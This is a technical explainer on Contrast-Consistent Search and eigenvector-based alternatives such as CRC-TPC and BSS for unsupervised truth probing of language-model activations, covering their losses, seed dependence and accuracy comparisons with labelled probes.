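# Closed-form eigenvector alternatives to Contrast-Consistent Search

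## Contrast pairs, the CCS loss and two ways of falling short

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses a language model's internal state to try to identify which of two opposite answers to a question is true, without labelled examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because the usual ways of training a model can pull its output away from the truth. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings of its answers may make mistakes that the raters cannot detect. If the model still carries information about what is true, a method that depends on neither its output nor human judgement might recover it.

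CCS uses gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments from a random starting point, and on some datasets the result depends on that starting point. Several related methods replace the search with an eigenvector computation, which has no random start and always gives the same result on the same data. Burns and colleagues proposed one of them, CRC-TPC, in the same paper as CCS; VINC, VINC-S, DRC and RRC came later. A repeatable result can still be wrong, so how much these methods improve on CCS depends on whether its errors come from the search or from the loss it minimizes.

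### From a question to a pair of vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. These numbers are called activations, and each list is a vector x, a point in a space with one dimension per number. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe is little more than one direction w in that space. It multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry of w and adds the products to get a single score, wᵀx.

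A question on its own is neither true nor false, so Burns and colleagues write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". These two texts form a contrast pair. They differ only in the answer they assert, so one is true and the other false. Burns and colleagues run the model on both texts and take the activations at the last token, written xᵢ⁺ for "Yes" and xᵢ⁻ for "No", where i is the question number. Any two mutually exclusive answers can replace "Yes" and "No", such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) points out that the construction fits any two-valued feature, not only truth. This makes CCS more widely useful, but also makes it easier for CCS to find a feature other than truth.

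The members of a pair differ in two obvious respects. One is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the second difference, Burns and colleagues compute the average activation of all the "Yes" texts and subtract it from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts with their own average. A simplified model shows why this works. Suppose that

xᵢ⁺ = cᵢ + a(yes) + sᵢt and xᵢ⁻ = cᵢ + a(no) − sᵢt,

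where cᵢ is whatever the two texts share (cats, mammals, the wording of the question), a(yes) and a(no) are the effects of the final word, t is the direction that encodes truth, and sᵢ is +1 when the right answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No". If half the right answers are "Yes", the sᵢ average to zero, and the mean of the "Yes" texts is c̄ + a(yes), with c̄ the average of the shared parts. Subtracting it leaves (cᵢ − c̄) + sᵢt. The "No" text becomes (cᵢ − c̄) − sᵢt, and the final word has dropped out of both.

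Subtracting a single mean from all the texts would leave the difference between a(yes) and a(no) in place. A probe along that difference could score every "Yes" text as true and every "No" text as false, which would be perfectly consistent but would make the answer to every question "Yes". The balance of the answers also matters, so Burns and colleagues balance their datasets. If nine answers in ten were "Yes", the sᵢ would average 0.8, and centring would shrink the truth signal from t to 0.2t for the majority and increase it from −t to −1.8t for the rest. They also rescale the activations, a step they call inessential.

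Centring removes only what is the same in every pair. If another property differs between the two members of a pair, and is sometimes on the "Yes" side and sometimes on the "No" side, it remains after centring, just as truth does.

### The loss, the prediction and the recipe

The probe turns a centred activation into a probability of truth, p(x) = σ(wᵀx + b), where b is an adjustable constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two terms for each pair:

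- consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

CCS adds the consistency and confidence terms and averages the sum over all pairs. The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would meet that condition, so the confidence term adds a penalty unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. If the probe gives "Cats are mammals: Yes" 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25, all from the confidence term. If it gives both zero, the loss is 1, all from the consistency term.

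After training, Burns and colleagues average the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))].

For the cat question this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, and since 0.85 exceeds 0.5 the prediction is "Yes".

They start from a random w of length one and run AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.01. They repeat this from ten random starts and keep the run with the lowest loss. This selection needs no labels, because the loss doesn't use any, but it relies on the assumption that low loss is a good guide to high accuracy.

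### Why the sign is open

Replacing w with −w and b with −b turns every probability p into 1 − p. This leaves the consistency term unchanged, and the confidence term too if the two probabilities sum to one, as they nearly do at a good solution. So the loss cannot distinguish a probe that scores truths high from one that scores falsehoods high. The trained probe sorts the answers into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is true.

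Burns and colleagues try both labelings on each test set and report the better accuracy. This makes small use of the labels and raises chance accuracy, so random guessing on 400 test questions would average about 52% instead of 50%. In an appendix they describe a way to tell which group is the true one without labels, at least in principle. If two statements land in different groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" is also false, and the group it lands in is the false group. This assumes that the model handles conjunctions correctly.

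Eigenvectors have the same ambiguity, so no method in this family removes it by changing the computation.

### Covariance and eigenvectors

The variance of a quantity measures how widely it spreads around its mean. The covariance of two quantities measures how they vary together. It is positive if they tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. If a matrix X holds the centred activations of n texts, one row per text, the covariance matrix Cov(X) = XᵀX/n contains the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. It also gives the spread along any direction w, since the scores wᵀx have variance wᵀCov(X)w.

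An eigenvector of a square matrix A is a vector v that A only stretches, shrinks or reverses: Av = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. If A is symmetric (equal to its own transpose), it has a full set of eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … at right angles to one another, each of length one. Any unit vector w is then a mixture c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … whose squared weights sum to one, and

wᵀAw = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

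The right-hand side is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it reaches that value when w is the corresponding eigenvector. The top eigenvector of a symmetric matrix A therefore maximises wᵀAw over all unit vectors. For example, if A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then wᵀAw is 2 along either axis, 3 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, and 1 along the other diagonal. The diagonals are the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 3 and 1.

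Two matrices are enough to describe a set of contrast pairs for this purpose. Let X⁺ hold the activations of all first members and X⁻ those of all second members, each centred on its own mean, with partners in the same row. Then

S = Cov(X⁺) + Cov(X⁻)
K = Cov(X⁺, X⁻) + Cov(X⁻, X⁺)

where Cov(X⁺, X⁻) = X⁺ᵀX⁻/n. S collects the variance within the two sets and K the covariance between partners. Along a direction w, wᵀSw is the variance of the first members' scores plus that of the second members' scores, and wᵀKw is twice the covariance between partners. In the simplified model above, partners agree along a direction that carries only shared content, so wᵀKw is positive there. They are opposites along a direction that carries only truth, so wᵀKw is negative. If the scores of every pair were exact opposites, wᵀKw would equal −wᵀSw, and the consistency loss would be zero. The eigenvector methods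 differ mainly in how they combine or weight these two matrices. CRC-TPC, for example, takes the top eigenvector of S − K, which is the main direction of variation in the pair differences.

This computation doesn't depend on a random start, but its result can still be sensitive to small changes in the data. The top eigenvector is less stable when the eigengap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues, is small. If those eigenvalues are 1.01 and 1.00, a change of 0.02 in the data can rotate the top eigenvector by 90 degrees.

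### Does the search arrive?

A convergence failure is a training run that ends at a solution which is poor by its own objective or which changes with the random seed, the number that fixes the starting point. Schouten and Bloem tested for the second symptom. They trained CCS probes from 30 seeds on each of nine datasets, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, an open-weight model from Meta. For every dataset they read the activations at two places, the token that states the answer and the period after it. Accuracies are in per cent, with the standard deviation over seeds:

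| Dataset | Answer token | Period token |
|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| sp_en_trans | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| amazon | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| imdb | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| ent_bank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| snli | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| copa | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| rte | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

On cities, which contains statements about the country a city lies in, the seed makes no visible difference. On snli, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation is 14 points at the answer token, and on ent_bank it is 16 points at the period. In both of these cases, at least half the runs did well, but the worst did no better than chance. Schouten and Bloem also give the minimum, median and maximum over 30 seeds, which are 49, 86 and 90% for snli at the answer token and 48, 93 and 94% for ent_bank at the period.

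The exact figures are uncertain. For ent_bank at the answer token, the table gives a mean of 79%, but the minimum they report elsewhere is 84%, so the two sets of numbers cannot summarise the same runs. Their version of CCS also differs slightly from the original, as it has no constant b and its confidence term treats probabilities near one and near zero alike. More important for anyone who follows the 2022 recipe, the spread is over individual starts, whereas Burns and colleagues keep the best of ten. That selection fixes the problem only if the inaccurate runs also end with a higher loss, which can't be determined from accuracies alone.

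A newer experiment on a larger model supports this. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) reimplemented CCS on Google's Gemma 3 and ran it 100 times on yes/no questions of basic fact, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. Only 70 runs reached 90% accuracy on held-out questions. The information was clearly present, since the model answered 99% of the general factual questions correctly and probes trained on labels worked reliably at the same layer.

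*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) analyses the stability of CCS under perturbation, using 16 models and matched pairs of harmful and safe statements. Stability here means that the probe's probabilities stay coherent when someone rewords or negates a statement. On the larger models, the paper's two coherence measures changed little between rephrased and negated pairs (by 0.030 and 0.073 on average) and much more when the word "not" was replaced with the meaningless string "ttt" (by 0.274 and 0.322), which is evidence that the probes respond to negation. The results give almost no evidence about convergence, because they are averages over ten training runs of 1,500 epochs, with no spread between runs reported.

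### How good is the answer it arrives at?

A probe's accuracy can vary little between seeds and still be poor. At the bottom of Schouten and Bloem's table, the period-token probes on copa, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, vary by only two points from seed to seed, but their average accuracy is 48%, which is no better than guessing.

One possible cause is a wrong-feature solution, in which the probe satisfies the objective well but finds a direction that encodes something other than truth. The loss has no term for truth, so any property that separates the two members of each pair can satisfy it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) gives an example for a wider group of methods that work without reliable labels. On LIAR, a collection of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts, the prompt specified factual correctness,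 yet the predictions of nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exception was an ensemble of probes built on principal components, which are themselves eigenvectors. The paper's explanation for the mismatch is that political leaning is more salient in the model's activations than correctness.

A CCS probe can also find the wrong feature without anyone noticing, as long as that feature happens to agree with truth. Lampinen and colleagues took the 70 CCS probes that had passed their 90% accuracy test and placed a long conversation before the same kind of factual question. The probes' accuracy often fell below chance, while the accuracy of directions fitted with labels held roughly steady on those general questions. Many of the CCS probes had therefore not found a direction that tracks truth across contexts.

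The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy an unlabelled method reaches on a dataset, compared with a probe trained on labels. Finding the wrong feature is only one possible cause of it. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on the correct answers, on ten datasets ranging from sentiment and topic classification to commonsense reasoning. Averaged over five models, CCS reached 71.2% and logistic regression reached 83.7%. (They tested a sixth model, T0, but left it out of the average because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.) The models' own answers, adjusted to split evenly between the two options, scored 67.2%. The gap between CCS and logistic regression ranged from under 8 points for DeBERTa and UnifiedQA to almost 18 for RoBERTa.

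These CCS figures come from the run with the lowest loss out of ten starts, scored with the more favourable sign. Unlucky starts can therefore explain the 12.5-point gap only to the extent that the run with the lowest loss was not the most accurate. The comparison also slightly favours the labelled probe, which took both members of the pair together as input and so could weight them differently, while CCS has to use one direction for both. Some of the gap may come from that extra freedom rather than from the labels.

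CCS falls further behind in later benchmarks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports results for CCS with its original settings, using the best layer and sign for each benchmark. CCS reached 67% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 63% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (comparisons between assistants' replies), where it was barely better than guessing. The paper's own method, which also uses no labels, reached 77%, 90.9% and 68%. The margins of error on the CCS figures are well under one point. If they cover repeated training runs, CCS scored nearly the same each time.

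## The top principal component of pair differences

Burns and colleagues tested Contrastive Representation Clustering by the top principal component (CRC-TPC) alongside CCS. It uses the same contrast pairs and centred activations as CCS but replaces the loss and the ten random starts with a single eigenvector, so there is no search that could fail to converge. If CRC-TPC falls about as far short of a labelled probe as CCS does, poor convergence is unlikely to be the main reason for CCS's shortfall.

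### The algorithm

A principal component of a set of points is an eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and the top one is the direction along which the points spread most. CRC-TPC finds this direction for the differences between partners:

1. Centre the "Yes" activations on their own mean and the "No" activations on theirs.
2. Subtract partners to get one difference per question, dᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻.
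3. Compute the covariance matrix of the differences and take its top eigenvector, w.
4. Answer "Yes" if the score wᵀdᵢ is above zero and "No" if it is below.

The sign of w is arbitrary, as it is for CCS, so "Yes" and "No" may be swapped throughout.

In the simplified model of a contrast pair, with balanced answers, subtraction also removes the shared content cᵢ and leaves dᵢ = 2sᵢt, where t is the truth direction and sᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the right answer. With labels, one could flip the differences so that they all ran from the false member to the true one, then average them to find the direction t. The average is zero without labels, because half the differences point in each direction. The covariance matrix avoids this cancellation because it averages products of the entries of dᵢ, which are the same for dᵢ and −dᵢ. In this model it equals 4ttᵀ. Its only eigenvector with a non-zero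 eigenvalue points along t, and CRC-TPC answers every question correctly.

Unbalanced answers reduce the variance along t. If nine in ten answers are "Yes", it falls from 4 to 1.44 (for a t of length one), though the differences still have the right signs. Truth would still be the top component in the simplified model, where only truth differs between partners. In real activations, other properties also differ, and one of them could then have more variance than truth.

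### Why the scale of a feature matters

The top principal component follows the property that varies most across the pair differences, which may not be truth. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the first axis encodes truth and the second encodes an unrelated property that also differs between partners, such as which statement sounds more positive. Four questions have the differences (±2, ±1), one for each combination of signs. The variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is diag(4, 1). Its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the truth axis.

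Now multiply the second coordinate of every difference by 3. The covariance matrix becomes diag(4, 9), and the top eigenvector is (0, 1).

| Right answer | Difference | Score | Difference after rescaling | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 1) | 2 | (2, 3) | 3 |
| Yes | (2, −1) | 2 | (2, −3) | −3 |
| No | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−2, 3) | 3 |
| No | (−2, −1) | −2 | (−2, −3) | −3 |

Before the change, the sign of the score gives the right answer for all four questions. Afterwards it does so for two, and reversing the sign doesn't help. A labelled probe could still separate the answers perfectly, because the first coordinate hasn't changed.

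For a rescaling factor k, the eigenvalues are 4 and k², so CRC-TPC's accuracy drops abruptly from 100% at k = 1.99 to 50% at k = 2.01. At k = 2 the eigengap is zero and every direction is equally good. Above k = 2, CRC-TPC finds the wrong feature, and it returns the same wrong axis every time it is run on the same data.

Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Stretching a direction in a network's activations does not change the network's behaviour if later layers shrink it by the same factor. In the example, a later layer that gave the second coordinate a third of its former weight would compute exactly what it did before. The variance along a direction therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale and need not reflect how much the model uses the feature.

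The usual preprocessing does little about this. Burns and colleagues divide the "Yes" activations by one number, based on the average length of the vectors, and do the same for the "No" activations. Each number applies equally to every direction, so the ratio of 4 to 9 doesn't change. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) divides by a standard deviation instead. If each coordinate has its own divisor, this removes the effect of stretching a single coordinate. But a language model's features generally don't line up with single coordinates, and a stretch along a direction that mixes coordinates would remain.

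Competing features of this kind are easy to create. When Laurito and colleagues added one of two random words to the end of each film-review prompt, CRC-TPC scored 51%, while a probe trained with labels scored 94%.

### Confidence and consistency inside a variance

CRC-TPC has no loss term for confidence or consistency, yet it favours both. For a direction w, let A = wᵀx⁺ be the score of the first member of a pair and B = wᵀx⁻ the score of the second. Both have mean zero after centring, so the variance of their difference is the average of (A − B)². Multiplying out the square gives

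Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when partners have opposite scores, which corresponds to negation consistency. This decomposition is due to the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose. Laurito and colleagues use it to explain why both CCS and CRC-TPC tend towards features with high variance in the pair differences.

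The same expansion works for whole matrices. If D = X⁺ − X⁻ holds the differences, one per row, then

Cov(D) = (X⁺ − X⁻)ᵀ(X⁺ − X⁻)/n
= Cov(X⁺) + Cov(X⁻) − Cov(X⁺, X⁻) − Cov(X⁻, X⁺)
= S − K.

CRC-TPC therefore maximises wᵀ(S − K)w over unit vectors, which rewards spread and penalises agreement between partners.

For example, a pair with scores 0.8 and −0.7 contributes 1.5² = 2.25 to the average, of which 1.13 comes from the size of the scores (0.64 + 0.49) and 1.12 from their opposite signs. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.7, their size still contributes 1.13, but their matching signs subtract 1.12, leaving 0.01.

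If every score had to lie between −1 and 1, Var(A − B) could be at most 4. It would reach 4 when each pair had one member at 1 and the other at −1, with the first member at 1 in half the pairs. This resembles an ideal CCS solution, in which one probability in each pair is 1 and the other is 0. But CRC-TPC doesn't bound its scores. In CCS, the function σ flattens out, so once a pair has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, moving them further apart barely lowers the loss. In CRC-TPC, a pair's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its score difference. One pair whose scores differ by 10 counts as much as a hundred pairs whose scores differ by 1, so a few extreme pairs can change the direction of the top component.

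A direction can also win on spread alone. Compare two directions:

- Along the first, Var(A) = Var(B) = 1 and Cov(A, B) = −1. Partners are exact opposites, and the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.
- Along the second, Var(A) = Var(B) = 5 and Cov(A, B) = 2.5. Partners tend to get similar scores, and the variance of the difference is 5 + 5 − 5 = 5.

If these are the two leading eigenvectors, CRC-TPC chooses the second, even though that eigenvector's scores violate negation consistency. CRC-TPC always weights S and K equally, so it can't be adjusted to give consistency more weight. EleutherAI's later method, VINC, has adjustable weights for this purpose. Schouten and Bloem found the same problem outside constructed examples when they applied CRC-TPC to activations at the period after the answer.

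### The 2022 comparison

Burns and colleagues ran CRC-TPC on the same six models and ten datasets as CCS. They drew 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 from COPA, the smallest), used 60% to find the direction and tested it on the rest. Each question appeared in about nine wordings, which they call prompts. They took activations from the last layer and centred them separately for each prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and prompts. BSS, a second version of Contrastive Representation Clustering, uses gradient descent.

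| Model | CCS | CRC-TPC | BSS | Logistic regression (labelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 83.7 |

On average, CRC-TPC is 1.1 points behind CCS and 13.6 points behind logistic regression, which uses labels. The 1.1-point gap could be sampling noise, since Burns and colleagues put a rough upper limit of 0.8 points on the standard error of such averages, but the 13.6-point gap is far too large for that. It can't come from a failed search either, because CRC-TPC finds the exact optimum of its objective. CCS is a similar 12.5 points behind logistic regression. The two gaps could have different causes, but more likely both arise because,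 in these activations, the direction that optimizes an unlabelled objective is often not the one that best separates true from false.

The average combines gains on some models with losses on others. On RoBERTa, CRC-TPC is 3.6 points better than CCS and also better than the model's own balanced answers, which are 64.3% accurate. On T5 and UnifiedQA, it is more than 3 points worse than CCS. On T0, which the average excludes, it is 12.3 points worse.

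T0 was previously trained on most of the datasets, which inflates the accuracy of its own answers and makes them an unfair baseline for CCS. This is a weaker reason to exclude T0 when comparing CCS with CRC-TPC, because both methods use the same activations. Including T0 would raise the mean accuracy for CCS to about 72.3%, lower the mean for CRC-TPC to 69.3%, and widen the gap from 1.1 to 2.9 points. T0 may well be unusual because of its training, as Burns and colleagues suggest, but logistic regression reaches 90.5% accuracy on its activations, so the truth signal is strong and the top principal component misses much of it.

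The accuracy of CRC-TPC also depends slightly more on the wording of the question than that of CCS. Its standard deviation across prompts averages 4.1 points, against 3.2 for CCS. On T0 the figures are 6.8 and 3.3. Removing the random start doesn't reduce this variation, because rephrasing the prompt changes the activations.

The figures for CRC-TPC and BSS are less certain than the table suggests, because the paper reports two sets of them. In at least one version, the main text gives means of 69.2% for CRC-TPC and 69.8% for BSS, while an appendix table gives the 70.1% and 70.2% shown here. The captions describe the same setting, and the CCS results are identical. The two sets differ most for CRC-TPC on T0, where the lower set has 58.9% with a standard deviation of 13.0 points across prompts. CRC-TPC has no random start, so the data, preprocessing or code must have differed between the two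 calculations. CCS has the highest mean in both sets, leading CRC-TPC by 2.0 points in the lower set and 1.1 points in the higher one.

The appendix table reports a test of misleading prompts, in which Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This prefix lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CRC-TPC, which uses the top component of the pair differences, was more stable on this model, falling only from 78.8% to 76.7%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Averaged over the five models, CRC-TPC barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. A prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so UnifiedQA may have been reacting to unusual text rather than imitating falsehoods.

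### How much of the work the pairs do

CCS consists of a way to build contrast pairs and a loss used to find a consistent direction in them. The 2022 results suggest that the pairs matter more than the loss, although explanations of the method usually emphasise the loss. CRC-TPC keeps the pairs but replaces the loss with an ordinary principal component, and it retains 97 or 98% of CCS's accuracy, depending on which set of figures one uses. This somewhat overstates how well CRC-TPC does, because guessing already gives about 50% accuracy. If one counts only accuracy above 50%, the figure is 91 or 95%.

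Another experiment fits this explanation. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on 1, 2, 4 and larger numbers of pairs, with 32 random draws of each size. A few pairs were often enough, and a single pair gave good results on some datasets, though this varied widely. If so few pairs are enough to find the direction, it is probably prominent in the activations. The experiment did use labels to choose the prompt on which each model's own answers were most accurate.

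*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) used a similar computation six years earlier to study gender stereotypes in word embeddings, which represented each word as a 300-dimensional vector. It took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and computed the principal components of the differences. The top component explained most of the variance, whereas for ten random vectors the share explained declines much more gradually from one component to the next. The pairs differed mainly in gender, and the top component largely captured gender even though the study used no loss for consistency or confidence.

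*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* differs from CRC-TPC in two important ways. The researchers knew which word in each pair was female, so they could check what the direction meant, whereas CRC-TPC is meant to find out which member of a pair is true. Their method also centres each pair on its own midpoint, which keeps the average difference between female and male words as part of the signal. CRC-TPC has to remove the average difference between "Yes" and "No" texts, because that difference mostly reflects the final word. It relies instead on variation around the average, which gives a weaker guarantee that the top component is the intended one.

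The evidence that the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs rather than the CCS loss is good but incomplete. The opposite test, using the CCS loss without pairs, is impossible because the loss is defined on pairs. Also, the decomposed variance, wᵀ(S − K)w, already favours confidence and consistency, so CRC-TPC replaces the CCS loss with a related objective. Similar accuracies may therefore mean either that the choice of objective hardly matters or that the two objectives are alike. The results on T0 suggest that the choice can matter a great deal, since CRC-TPC reaches 65.3% with the same kind of pairs, compared with 77.6% for CCS and 79.0% for BSS.

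One proposed explanation for the remaining gap is the constant b in the CCS probe. CCS can adjust b during training, while CRC-TPC always places its threshold at zero. If the two methods find equally good directions and only CRC-TPC's threshold is off, a better threshold should close the gap. Two tests would show this, but the 2022 comparison includes neither. One is to compare the methods by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold because it is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. The other is to look for two clusters in CRC-TPC's scores and put the threshold between them.

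The formula for CCS predictions makes this explanation less plausible. CCS answers "Yes" when ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] exceeds 0.5, which is the same as p(x⁺) > p(x⁻). Since σ always increases, this holds exactly when

wᵀx⁺ + b > wᵀx⁻ + b,

and b cancels. CCS therefore answers "Yes" when wᵀ(x⁺ − x⁻) is above zero, which is also the rule in CRC-TPC. The constant can influence which w the training finds, but it cannot shift the threshold for the final answer. A better threshold might still raise the accuracy of CRC-TPC, for instance when the test answers are unbalanced, but it might raise that of CCS too. On the same centred activations, any difference in accuracy between them has to come from the direction.

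Principal components also have the practical advantage of coming in an ordered list. In the rescaled example with covariance diag(4, 9), truth is the second component, and plotting both components shows all four groups. However, one needs labels or other information to tell which component is truth.

### Bimodal salience search

The second version of Contrastive Representation Clustering is an attempt to remove the dependence on scale. Bimodal salience search (BSS) looks for a direction along which the pair differences form two tight groups, however far apart the groups are in absolute terms. Burns and colleagues minimise

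L(w) = [Var(z | z < 0) + Var(z ≥ 0 group)] / Var(z), with z = wᵀd.

The numerator is the variance of the negative scores plus the variance of the non-negative scores, and the denominator is the variance of all scores. Doubling every score multiplies both by four, so L does not change. L is near zero when the negative and non-negative scores each form a very tight group, and about 0.73 when the scores are normally distributed around zero.

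In the example with differences (±2, ±1), the scores along the truth axis are 2 and −2. Neither group has any variance, so L is zero. Along the other axis the scores are 1 and −1, and L is again zero. Multiplying the second axis by 3 leaves L at zero on both axes, so the rescaling no longer favors the second axis. But the two axes are tied under BSS, and the starting point determines which one it finds.

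Variation in the scores within each group can break the tie, though not always in favour of truth. Suppose the model is more confident in some answers than in others, so that the truth scores are 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5 in equal numbers. The variance within each group is 0.25 and the total variance is 4.25, so L = 0.5/4.25, or about 0.12. A competing property with scores of exactly 1 and −1 still gives L = 0, so BSS selects it over truth. BSS gives no advantage to features with larger scores, but it favours those whose scores vary less within each group relative to the total variance.

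BSS also lacks a closed-form solution. L resembles the criterion of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating labelled groups. That method has an eigenvector solution because the labels fix the groups in advance. In BSS, the sign of the score determines the group, so turning w can move a question from one group to the other and change the variances being compared. Burns and colleagues therefore use gradient descent, with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.1. They run 20 epochs from each of 20 random directions of length one, rescale w to length one after every step, and keep the direction with the lowest loss. Like CCS, BSS can end at a poor local optimum, and its result can depend on the seed.

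Averaged over five models, BSS and CRC-TPC score almost the same, at 70.2% and 70.1%. On T0, which is not in that mean, BSS is 13.7 points better. This gap would be expected if some feature other than truth has the most variance in T0's pair differences, as the second axis does in the rescaled example. It doesn't prove that scale is the cause, because BSS, unlike CRC-TPC, also favors two separate groups.

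## What the CCS loss rewards, and why the starting point matters

CRC-TPC's objective is a quadratic form wᵀAw, in which every term multiplies two entries of w. The top eigenvector maximises it, so CRC-TPC needs no search. Only one of the two terms in the CCS loss is close to a quadratic form. Both can make the trained probe depend on its starting point, but for different reasons.

### The consistency term

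Write z⁺ = wᵀx⁺ and z⁻ = wᵀx⁻ for the scores of the two members of a pair, and leave out the constant b. Near zero the function σ is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4. At z = 0.5 the line gives 0.625 and the true value is 0.622. The consistency term then becomes

[σ(z⁺) + σ(z⁻) − 1]² ≈ [(z⁺ + z⁻)/4]² = (wᵀ(x⁺ + x⁻))²/16.

The average of this over all pairs is wᵀ(S + K)w/16. The approximation is inaccurate for large scores, but it has the same zeros as the exact expression, since σ(z⁺) and σ(z⁻) sum to one only when z⁻ = −z⁺.

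The sum z⁺ + z⁻ is small when partners have opposite scores. It is also small when both scores are close to zero, whatever their signs. Compare two directions:

- Along a truth direction, the scores have variance 0.25 in each set and covariance −0.24, so partners are almost exact opposites. The sum has variance 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.48 = 0.02, and the consistency loss is about 0.0013.
- Along an idle direction, where the activations barely vary, the scores have variance 0.0025 in each set and no covariance. The sum has variance 0.005, and the loss is about 0.0003.

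The idle direction has a quarter of the loss, although its scores carry no information about which member is true.

Having fewer training pairs than activation dimensions creates a further problem. For example, 600 training pairs give 600 vectors x⁺ + x⁻, which span at most 599 dimensions after centring. If the activations have 1,024 dimensions, at least 425 dimensions remain in which the centred training sums are all zero. Any w in that subspace is perfectly consistent on the training pairs, even if it does badly on new ones. If gradient descent minimises only the consistency term, the solution it reaches depends on where it starts.

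### The confidence term

The confidence term squares the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference. Using the same straight-line approximation, keeping only the first-order terms and averaging over centred pairs gives

confidence ≈ ¼ − ⅛ · average of |z⁺ − z⁻|.

This is not a quadratic form. Doubling w would quadruple a quadratic form, but it only doubles the absolute difference. The absolute value also has a corner where the two scores cross, and quadratic forms are smooth. For large scores, the confidence term levels off near zero, which a quadratic form doesn't do.

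CRC-TPC maximises the average of (z⁺ − z⁻)², so near zero the two methods differ mainly in whether they use the absolute difference or its square. That seems a minor change, but it can create a second solution. Take the four questions with differences (±2, ±1), where the first axis encodes truth, and suppose that partners are exact opposites, so that x⁺ is half the difference and x⁻ is minus that half. The consistency term is then zero for every w, and only confidence matters. For a unit vector w at an angle θ to the truth axis:

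- The average squared difference is 4cos²θ + sin²θ. It is highest on the truth axis and lowest on the other axis.
- The average absolute difference is the larger of 2|cos θ| and |sin θ|. It has one peak on the truth axis, with height 2, and another on the other axis, with height 1.

The exact CCS loss has the same two solutions. If w has length 2, the loss is 0.014 on the truth axis and 0.072 on the other, and a small rotation away from either axis increases the loss. The loss peaks between them, at about 63 degrees from the truth axis. A search that goes downhill in small steps reaches the truth axis if it starts closer to that axis than the peak is. Otherwise it reaches the other axis, where the probe has 50% accuracy. With a random starting angle, this happens about 30% of the time.

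The random probe in effect gives each question a provisional answer. The confidence term then pushes w towards x⁺ − x⁻ if z⁺ is currently the larger score and away from it otherwise, which reinforces the probe's initial answer. If enough of those answers agree with some other property, training can settle on that property. We can't tell from two dimensions how often this happens in a language model, but the mechanism would produce the wide spread between seeds that Schouten and Bloem found on snli.

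### Training with one term at a time

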